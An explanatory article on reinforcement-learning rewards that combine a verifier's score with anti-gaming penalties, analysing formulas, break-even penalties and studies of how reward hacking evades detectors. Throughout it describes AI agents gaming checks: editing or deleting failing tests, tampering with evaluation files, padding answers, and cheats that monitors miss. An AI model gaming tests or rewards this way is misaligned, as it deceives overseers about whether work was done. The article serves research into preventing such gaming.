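# Rewards that combine a verifier's score with penalties for gaming, and how reward hacking still gets past them

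## What is a composite reward, and why add penalties to a verifier's score?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling tools. The reward is the training procedure's only information about what the developers want, so if deleting a failing test raises the reward, training produces an agent that deletes failing tests.

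A composite reward is one response to this problem. Its main part is a score from a verifier, meaning a program, test suite or model that checks the agent's work. From that score the designer subtracts anti-gaming penalties, which apply when the agent's behaviour looks like an attempt to raise the score without doing the work. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a language model on medical multiple-choice questions with a reward of this kind:

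total reward = w₁ × correctness − w₂ × (answer given without reasoning) − w₃ × (wrong structure)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a wrong answer that is also badly formatted. The w's are positive weights that the designer tunes.

### One step of training

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier practice used a second model, trained on human preferences, to grade responses. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a checking function for school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions whose constraints a program can check. The function returned 10 if the answer was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise.

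The score then has to change the model. A common way to do this is group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent's current way of choosing actions, its policy, makes several separate attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt is a rollout. Training then compares every rollout with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

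A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In an invented example, the policy makes four attempts to repair a bug, and the verifier runs the repository's tests at the end of each attempt. The last two columns include a penalty of 1 for editing the tests.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Verifier's score | Advantage | Composite reward | Advantage with penalty |
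|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaired the bug | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Edited the test so that it passes | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Tried a repair that fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Gave up | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the verifier's score alone reinforces A and B equally. Basic GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the command that altered the test is reinforced as much as any legitimate step. The penalty lowers B's reward to the level of the failures, and A is reinforced more strongly because it is now the only success in its group.

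Because each rollout is compared with the others in its group, if all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that this happens with a pass-or-fail score both early in training, when every attempt fails, and late, when every attempt succeeds. In their example, again a bug-fix task, all four rollouts fail a hidden test. A penalty for destructive commands or edited test files gives them different rewards, so the policy can learn which failures were worse.

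Penalties can therefore teach behavior that the outcome score doesn't measure. On TerminalBench, where an agent issues real shell commands, Li and Shi trained a small model with and without a penalty for harmful actions. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Task success did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but at roughly 10% it was too low to show much about how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success.

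### What the verifier's score measures

The literature has no standard name for the verifier's part of the reward. "Impact score" is a descriptive label for a measure of how much the agent's work changed what the designer wanted changed. This measure usually takes one of three forms.

Most often the score records only the final result:

score = 1 if the finished work passes the check, 0 if it does not

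*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents this way. Its verifier runs on the repository as the agent leaves it, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent produced that state.

Where the aim is improvement, designers compare the situation before and after:

score = (old running time) / (new running time), or (tests passing after) − (tests passing before)

In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The reward for a correct kernel is the geometric mean of its speed-ups over a published baseline across a set of workloads. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compares a similar ratio, with −1 for incorrect code, with a coarser scheme that gave fixed rewards for reaching set milestones. Correctness was about the same, but the milestones led to better-optimised kernels. The researchers attribute this to noise in running times, which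 a raw ratio passes on to the policy.

The remaining form asks how much worse the result becomes when the agent's contribution is missing:

score = (reward with the agent's part) − (reward without it)

This is useful for teams of agents, where a joint result doesn't show what each agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) defines each agent's marginal contribution this way. However, the measure is hard to interpret. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe a region and another agent combines their findings into a report. Removing one regional finding gives the combining agent a kind of input it did not train on, so the drop in score partly measures how well that agent copes. A simple shared reward was good enough there. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) adds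 that deleting an agent changes the input to every later agent that reads its messages. The resulting error does not change the ranking of alternatives at a single decision, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

### Why a high score can mean little

The designer cares about the true reward, which is the score they would give if they knew everything about whether the agent did the task as intended. Training almost never has access to that score, so it uses a measurable stand-in called a proxy reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every verifier is a proxy, because people cannot state their intentions in full and often notice an omission only when a counterexample turns up. For example, a test suite can pass a wrong solution or fail a right one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the same point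 about rewards from mathematical checkers, which many people take to be safe from gaming. A check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

An oracle is a verifier that is exactly right about the true goal, by assumption or by construction. Researchers sometimes build one for evaluation, to see how the proxy diverges from the true goal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a narrow task in which a model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that decided it. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered in each case. The researchers then trained a model on a flawed verifier, which gave credit if the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not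 penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, but the oracle's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. Training the same model on the oracle's own reward raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs, so the model was capable of better explanations.

What happened under the flawed verifier is called reward hacking, which informally means gaining proxy reward by behaviour that does not serve the true goal. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where hacks are easy to count. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can write both to the file that states the problem and to the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is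 never used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. A model that can hack does not necessarily learn to. Of eight off-the-shelf models trained directly on the proxy reward, two learned to exploit it and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

Average reward does not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones that the verifier passes, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call "accepted errors" in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the average reward is the share of correct responses plus the share of accepted errors. Suppose a policy begins with 50% correct responses and 10% accepted errors, and ends with 40% correct and 40% accepted errors. Its average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though it has become worse at the task.

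Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The best-known example in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would assume the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course.

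The learning itself had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) attributes the behavior to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward along the way so that it does not have to learn from the final outcome alone. The intermediate reward changed which policy was best, because circling in the lagoon earned more points than racing. Language models show the same pattern. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

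### What the penalties are meant to catch

If the score can rise in unwanted ways, an obvious step is to list those ways and add a penalty for each. Designers commonly penalise five kinds of behaviour.

- Tampering with tests or files. This penalty is for the agent that changes the check instead of the work. In an automated review of coding rollouts, the Qwen Team found tampering with the tests in 3.69% and with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.25%. Both groups passed less often than the average rollout, so in that already hardened environment tampering was not a reliable route to reward. Some designers block the behaviour where they can: Du and colleagues hide the repository's history while the agent works and put network restrictions under a component that it cannot modify.
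- Forbidden actions. These are shortcuts or harms that a machine can recognise from the action itself, such as a destructive command or a repeat of a request that the user has just refused. In *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing graphics-processor code, the model optimised the easy operations and left the important ones to an existing library. The researchers responded by giving zero reward to any response that used the library's functional operators.
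- Excessive length or repetition. The target is padding, which can raise a score when a longer answer has more chances to contain whatever the verifier looks for. Arunkumar and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from an explanation that exceeds a limit. The Tulu 3 team gave −10 to responses that hit the length cap unfinished, mainly to make the model complete its answers.
- Wrong format. Bin Tarek and Beheshti wanted reasoning that a doctor could inspect. One of their penalties applies when the reasoning section resembles stock phrases that merely announce an answer, and another when too many words come before that section begins.
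- A monitor's suspicion. A monitor is a model that looks for signs of cheating, including cheats for which nobody has written a rule. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a checking model examines the code whenever the reward makes a sudden leap, with the three most similar known cheats in front of it for comparison.

When the Qwen Team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour during training, the share of tasks the agent resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of a standard coding benchmark. The share it resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

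But a penalty depends on a detector, the rule or model that decides when behaviour looks suspicious, and the detector's output is another measurable proxy for what the designer wants. In the access-control experiment, the model padded its list of reasons while its word counts stayed unremarkable, so a length limit had little to catch. Extra terms can also become targets themselves. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a medical search agent with a reward for correct answers plus a small bonus for good format. The format score rose steadily, but correctness did not improve until the developers gave the bonus only for correct answers.

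It may be hard to tell from the training numbers whether a penalty has worked. In a toy experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on the proxy alone ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It twice used an action that covers things up, and it made no deliveries. A second agent, trained under a constraint against gaming, also ended with a proxy reward of 23, but it never used the cover action and reached a true reward of 2.

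The researchers could tell those agents apart because they had the true reward. A developer training an agent on real work usually has only the composite reward, which is itself a proxy, and training optimizes it just as hard as it would the verifier's score alone. The developer therefore can't tell from the reward whether adding the penalty produced an agent that does more of the work or one whose cheating the detector no longer flags.

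## How can a score and its penalties be combined?

Suppose a verifier gives each attempt a score S between 0 and 1, and a detector outputs D, which is 1 if the attempt looks like gaming and 0 if it doesn't. Training needs a single reward, R. Most designs compute R from S and D in one of four ways.

Subtraction takes a fixed amount off the score of a flagged attempt:

R = S − wD

The designer chooses the weight w, and how large it has to be depends on how often the detector catches the cheat.

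A gate, or product, cancels the score altogether, so every flagged attempt earns 0:

R = S(1 − D)

A bounded or stratified combination groups attempts into classes by the verifier's score and lets the other signal rank them only within a class. With a yes-or-no detector, a simple version is

R = S + b(1 − 2D)

where b is less than half the gap between neighbouring scores. An unflagged attempt moves up by b and a flagged one moves down by b, but neither moves far enough to overtake an attempt in another class.

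A constraint sets a limit d on the share of attempts that the detector flags, and training maximises S subject to that limit. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns this back into a subtraction whose weight changes during training:

R = S − λD, where λ ← max(0, λ + η(flagged share − d))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier λ rises while the share of attempts that the detector flags is above the limit, and falls once it drops below. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of a penalty for each one.

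### Six behaviours under each formula

The invented example below applies all four formulas to six attempts at one task. It uses w = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and it shows the constraint early in training (λ = 0.2) and after λ has risen to 1.5. Both cheats have a true reward of 0, the same as doing nothing.

| Behaviour | True reward | S | D | Subtraction | Gate | Bounded | Constraint, early | Constraint, late |
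|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full honest success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged cheat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Unflagged cheat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work flagged by mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

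Every formula gets some of the rankings wrong. Early in training, the constraint makes the same errors as the subtraction.

| Ranking the designer wants | Subtraction | Gate | Bounded | Constraint, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half success above the flagged cheat | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Flagged cheat no better than doing nothing | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Mistakenly flagged work above half success | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
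| Mistakenly flagged work above doing nothing | Right | Tie | Right | Wrong |
| Mistakenly flagged work level with full honest success | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mistakenly flagged work above the flagged cheat | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Half success above the unflagged cheat | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Full honest success above the unflagged cheat | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

No formula can break the tie in the last row. Full honest success and the unflagged cheat have the same S and D, so any function of S and D gives them the same reward. The flagged cheat and the mistakenly flagged honest work also share their S and D, so no formula can rank the cheat below half success and the honest work above it. A designer who adjusts the formula or the weight is choosing whether to rank the cheat too high or the honest work too low. Avoiding both errors takes better information, from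 either a verifier that the cheat can't pass or a detector that separates the cheat from honest work.

The forms also differ in how much an agent can lose by cheating. Under a gate, a caught cheat gets 0 and an undetected one gets 1. An agent that can't do the task would get 0 anyway, so it loses nothing by trying to cheat. Subtraction can make a caught cheat score below 0 if w is greater than 1, but then mistakenly flagged work also scores lower than doing nothing.

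### Subtraction in a medical model

Bin Tarek and Beheshti's reward for medical question answering subtracts two penalties from a correctness score. The weights are 1.0 for correctness, 0.5 for the penalty on answering without reasoning and 0.3 for the penalty on wrong structure. For the first penalty, a program measures how close the reasoning section is in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity passes a threshold, that similarity, which is at most 1, becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount triggered by a word count.

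These weights are mild. A right answer loses at most 0.5 if its reasoning section only states the answer, and it still scores higher than a wrong answer with proper reasoning, which gets 0. The designer may want that ordering, since a right answer has some value even without visible reasoning, but it means the penalty favours reasoning only where reasoning lowers accuracy only slightly.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 medical exam questions. They tested each model on 200 more questions from the same source and 200 health questions from another benchmark, and compared it with a version trained without the penalties.

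| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other benchmark | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, other benchmark | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen but had only a small effect on Llama. On the unfamiliar questions, both measures got worse for Llama, though a difference of four or five points on 200 questions could be chance.

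A further test, run at several detection thresholds, shows the effect of each penalty separately. Total violations fell from 13% to 2%, and nearly all of them were structural. Even the model trained without penalties gave answers without reasoning 1% of the time or less, so the penalty for such answers had almost nothing to reduce. The other penalty, a word count, produced most of the measured reduction.

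The same two detectors that set the penalties also measure these violation rates, so a model that found another shortcut would count as clean. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked two outside models to judge 50 responses, but for the model trained with penalties, the judges' ratings of reward hacking had zero correlation with each other.

### Gates and vetoes

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use a gate for open-ended instructions, where S is the share of yes-or-no criteria that a response satisfies. At each training step, a judge model compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the response appears to exploit a criterion, the judge either rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. The reward is then

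R = S × (1 if the response breaks no prohibition, 0 otherwise)

Because the reward is a product, a response cannot make up for breaking a prohibition by satisfying other criteria, as it could if the prohibitions only counted towards the average.

A full gate also discards everything else the reward measures about a flagged attempt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, cancel only the part that the exploit inflates. They trained an image generator on three scores: a model's prediction of which images people prefer, a check that the image contains what the user asked for, and a check for unwanted additions. When they examined 205 failures, they found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style.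 They built detectors for both and let them veto the preference score. With P for that score, measured relative to the average, and V = 1 for a detected exploit, the rule is

P′ = P − V × max(P, 0)

A flagged image loses any above-average preference score but keeps a below-average one. An unflagged image gains nothing for being clean.

Ban and colleagues compared this veto with adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward as another term. A judge model preferred images from the generator trained with the veto to the original model's 63% of the time, compared with 53% for the additive version. With a different preference model, the figures were 57% and 42%. The researchers argue that a bonus for satisfying the detectors gives training another target to exploit, while a veto does not. However, they ran each condition only once and reported the best of five checkpoints. The veto also did no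 better overall than leaving the detectors out, which gave 64% and 58%, but clean text accounted for a larger share of wins with the veto (9%) than without it (3%).

The same project reduced false positives by having a classifier first decide whether each exploit would be a fault for the given prompt. Photorealism, for example, is a fault only if the user wanted something else. Without this step, the win rate fell from 63% to 56% with one preference model and hardly changed with the other. The classifier uses information that is in neither S nor D, so it can do better than any formula that uses only those two numbers.

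### When a constraint works better than a product

A gate can leave the model with little to learn from, because an attempt that breaks one rule gets the same zero as an attempt that breaks all of them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a driving benchmark whose official score multiplies the results of four rules by an average of measures like progress and comfort. Each rule, such as causing no collisions or staying on the drivable area, contributes a 0 or a 1.

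| Training reward | Official score, ordinary scenes | Official score, corrective scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| The official product | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Constraint, with a 1% limit on violations of each of three rules | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training directly on the official score made that score worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever any factor is zero. The equal-weight sum failed because extra progress could offset broken rules. In the ordinary scenes, the progress measure rose from 0.836 to 0.968, while compliance with the drivable area fell from 0.789 to 0.625. The constraint prevented this trade-off by raising the multiplier on any rule the policy broke too often.

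The simulator in this experiment detects violations reliably, so the result concerns how well a policy learns from each form of reward and doesn't show that a constraint resists gaming. A constraint only limits how often the detector flags something, so a policy can satisfy it by cheating in ways the detector misses.

In group-relative training, it also matters whether rewards are added before or after they are standardised. Take a group of two attempts and two rewards, where one attempt earns nothing. If the other earns 1 on a single reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns 1 on both, they are 0 and 2. Standardising the totals within the group gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so earning the second reward makes no difference. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by standardising each reward separately before adding them. Girgis and colleagues show that the problem is worse with multipliers,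 because if the terms are added first, raising one multiplier changes the spread of the total and therefore the influence of every other term. Their constraint scored 0.743 on ordinary scenes when the terms were added first and 0.774 when they were standardised first.

### Keeping a second signal below the verifier

HERO is a bounded combination whose second signal measures an answer's quality rather than suspected gaming. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) first compared graders on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model, which gives each answer a continuous quality score, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at a lenient threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

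HERO uses the checker to decide the class and the reward model to rank answers inside it. Let q be an answer's reward-model score, rescaled within its class so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

R = −α + 2αq if the checker rejects the answer

R = (1 − β) + 2βq if the checker accepts it

When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model's errors can't give a rejected answer a higher reward than an accepted one.

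Tao and colleagues used HERO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with checkable answers. The model averaged 66.3% on two hard-to-check tests, compared with 54.6% when trained on the reward model alone and 57.1% when trained on the checker alone. On four easily checked tests, the averages were 62.0%, 56.4% and 58.3%, respectively. HERO's advantage on the hard-to-check tests shrank when the training problems were also hard to check, with averages of 56.5%, 53.7% and 54.2%. Some of the gain comes from another part of HERO, which gives more weight to problems where the reward-model scores vary widely. Without this weighting, accuracy on one of the hard-to-check tests fell from 73.2% to 69.4%.

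The best band width depended on the task. Narrow bands (α = 0.05) did best on easily checked problems, and wider ones (0.1 or 0.2) helped when the checker rejected many correct answers. Ranking the rejected answers mattered more than ranking the accepted ones. This fits how group-relative training works, since the policy would otherwise learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

That benefit carries a risk when every attempt in a group fails. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then stretches the narrow band back to full size, so the reward model alone determines the update. The bounds control how attempts rank across classes, but they don't limit the reward model's influence within a class. They also don't help against a cheat that fools the checker, because any accepted answer earns at least 0.95.

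*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the second signal only in groups where the verifier's scores provide no guidance. This signal comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If a group contains both successes and failures, training uses only the verifier's scores. If every attempt fails, each step receives the sum of the process reward model's scores from that step onwards, standardised across the group.

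Replacing the verifier's reward with step scores can sharply lower accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 39.8% with the verifier alone. Using the product of the step scores instead cut this to 14.2%, while using that product only in all-fail groups gave 39.6%. The full VeriGate method reached 41.6%, or 34.0% without its gate. The gate therefore prevented a large loss, but the full method beat the verifier alone by only 1.8 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.6 points (62.3% against 61.7%).

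Agrawal and colleagues also trained on problems so hard that the verifier's score stayed near zero. When the reward was the product of step scores, it rose quickly while correctness barely changed. The resulting solutions averaged 0.508 on the process reward model used in training but 0.033 on a different one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.201 and 0.142 respectively, which suggests that training fitted them less closely to the quirks of one model. Each method solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

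### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has a well-known guarantee about adding terms to a reward, which solves a problem older than language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

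Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a measure of closeness to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must then be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards over three moves add up to

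[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential cancels in the sum. If all episodes end at the same potential, usually 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. This also holds with discounting, because the factor γ in each term matches the discount on the next. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same constant, so the best policy remains the best and, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, the whole ordering of policies by return is unchanged.

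In an example from Klassen's lecture, each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each state toward the goal, the move back loses the 3 again, and the two moves together earn −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

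The same cancellation is useful in the verifier's part of a composite reward. If a coding agent earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass but loses nothing when a passing test breaks, it can collect reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. If the agent also loses a point whenever a passing test breaks, the undiscounted total depends only on how many tests passed at the start and at the end.

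An anti-gaming penalty is normally meant to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping is designed not to do. If deleting a failing test is the best policy under the verifier's score, the penalty has to make some other policy better. A potential-based penalty would take a point away when the agent deleted the test and give it back before the episode ended, so deletion would remain the best policy.

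A penalty that works therefore falls outside the guarantee. Ng and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term may make an inferior policy the best one. For a penalty, those assumptions concern the detector's accuracy. The new best policy may avoid a legitimate way of solving the task if the detector often flags it, and a cheat that the detector never flags keeps its full score.

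## How strong must a penalty be, and what goes wrong when it is too strong?

A penalty for cheating must be large enough that some other behaviour earns more reward on average than cheating does. How large depends on how often cheating and honest work each pass the verifier, and how often the detector flags each.

### The break-even penalty

Suppose a cheat passes the verifier with probability h, and the detector flags it with probability d. Honest work passes with probability p, and the detector mistakenly flags it with probability f. A pass earns 1 and a flag costs w, whether or not the attempt passed. The average rewards are

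cheating: h − wd

honest work: p − wf

Honest work earns more when p − wf > h − wd, which rearranges to w(d − f) > h − p. If the detector flags cheats more often than honest work (d > f), cheating stops paying once

w > (h − p)/(d − f)

The top of the fraction is how much more often cheating passes. The bottom is how much more often the detector flags it.

If a cheat always passes (h = 1) and an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, a detector that flags 90% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts gives a break-even penalty of 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. At that penalty, both behaviours earn about 0.27 on average. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used matching detector rates, training a coding model against a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. On the paper's reward scale, a cheat was worth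 0.8 and an attempt to solve the problem about 1.25, and the model's performance after training was consistent with that difference.

If the task is easier and the agent solves it 80% of the time, a penalty of 0.25 is enough. If the task stays hard and the detector catches only half the cheats, the penalty has to exceed 1.63. If the detector flags cheats and honest work equally often, no penalty works, because it lowers the average reward for both by the same amount and cheating still earns more. If the detector flags honest work more often than cheats, a larger penalty increases cheating's advantage.

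Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar boundary for verifiers that make mistakes. It depends on the rate at which a verifier passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. In their model of GRPO, accuracy improves when this difference is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. The same boundary appeared when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial verifier errors. A detector must meet a stricter condition than their verifier, because d − f must be positive and the penalty must also outweigh the cheat's higher pass rate.

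The reasoning behind the formula comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, only the expected punishment matters, meaning the probability of conviction times the severity of the sentence. Later economists added wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, give the resulting condition for deterrence:

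sanction / gain from crime > 1 / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ is the chance of convicting an innocent person and e₂ is the chance of acquitting a guilty one. Substituting f for e₁, d for 1 − e₂ and h − p for the gain gives the break-even formula. So flagging one more honest attempt in a hundred raises the break-even penalty by the same amount as missing one more cheat in a hundred.

Becker's argument also suggests that an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more. A developer might likewise inspect one rollout in ten and multiply the penalty by ten. That can fail under group-relative training, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the penalty's scale. If one rollout in a group of eight incurs a penalty and the other seven earn equal rewards, the penalized rollout's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A larger penalty therefore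 can't make up for rarer inspection. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a version of this for models that lose points for wrong answers. When the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, a penalty of any size acts like a penalty of 1.

The break-even penalty also varies between tasks. A penalty of 1 is enough at a 35% success rate, but with the same detector, the penalty must be 1.19 on a problem that the agent solves 5% of the time. If the penalty is 1 on every problem, the agent can do best by working honestly on the problems it finds easy and cheating on the rest.

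### Testing penalties with a perfect detector

Khalifa, Khan and their co-workers tested penalties under ideal conditions, with a detector that caught every cheat and never flagged an honest answer. In Countdown-Code, their arithmetic puzzle environment, the model can rewrite both the problem file and the test file. A wrong answer passes only if the model has changed at least one of these files, so comparing them with the originals exposes every cheat. If the detector had recognised changes to only one file, cheating through the other would still have earned full reward.

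Khalifa and colleagues first needed a model that cheated heavily, and a small flaw in earlier training data produced one. OpenAI's o4-mini generated 16,000 worked solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers trained several models to imitate the solutions they kept, then trained them further by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, using the proxy reward.

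Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat without the imitation stage, but after that stage it began reinforcement learning at a cheating rate near zero and ended above 96%. After the same treatment, Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check, as some of o4-mini's cheating solutions did, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone always changed the problem.

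Small models needed a higher concentration of bad examples. The researchers kept the imitation set at 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every concentration. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest concentration and around half with the two higher ones.

The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model. The reward was

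R = 1 if the model solves the original problem and the test passes

R = 1 − w if the test passes because the model cheated

R = 0 if the test fails

with w set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A cheat therefore earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and a failed honest attempt earned 0. With h = 1, d = 1 and f = 0, the break-even formula reduces to w > 1 − p. A penalty of 0.25 makes honesty the better choice only on problems that the model solves more than 75% of the time. For 0.5 the threshold is 50%, and for 0.75 it is 25%. At any penalty below 1, cheating is still the best choice on a problem that the model can't solve.

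Group-relative training adds a complication. The table shows the advantage of a cheating rollout in three hypothetical groups of eight rollouts. A positive number means training reinforces the cheat.

| Group | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest successes, 4 cheats | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 honest successes, 4 cheats, 2 failures | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 4 cheats, 4 failures | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

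The size of a penalty below 1 matters only in the middle row. The smallest penalty discourages cheating as much as the largest when cheating is compared only with honest successes, and cheating is still fully reinforced under any of these penalties when it is compared only with failures.

In the experiment, all three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The true reward recovered and kept rising. The top row of the table may explain why even 0.25 helped, since cheats will be the worst results in many groups when a model often succeeds honestly. The bottom row suggests that any remaining cheating would concentrate on problems the model rarely solves.

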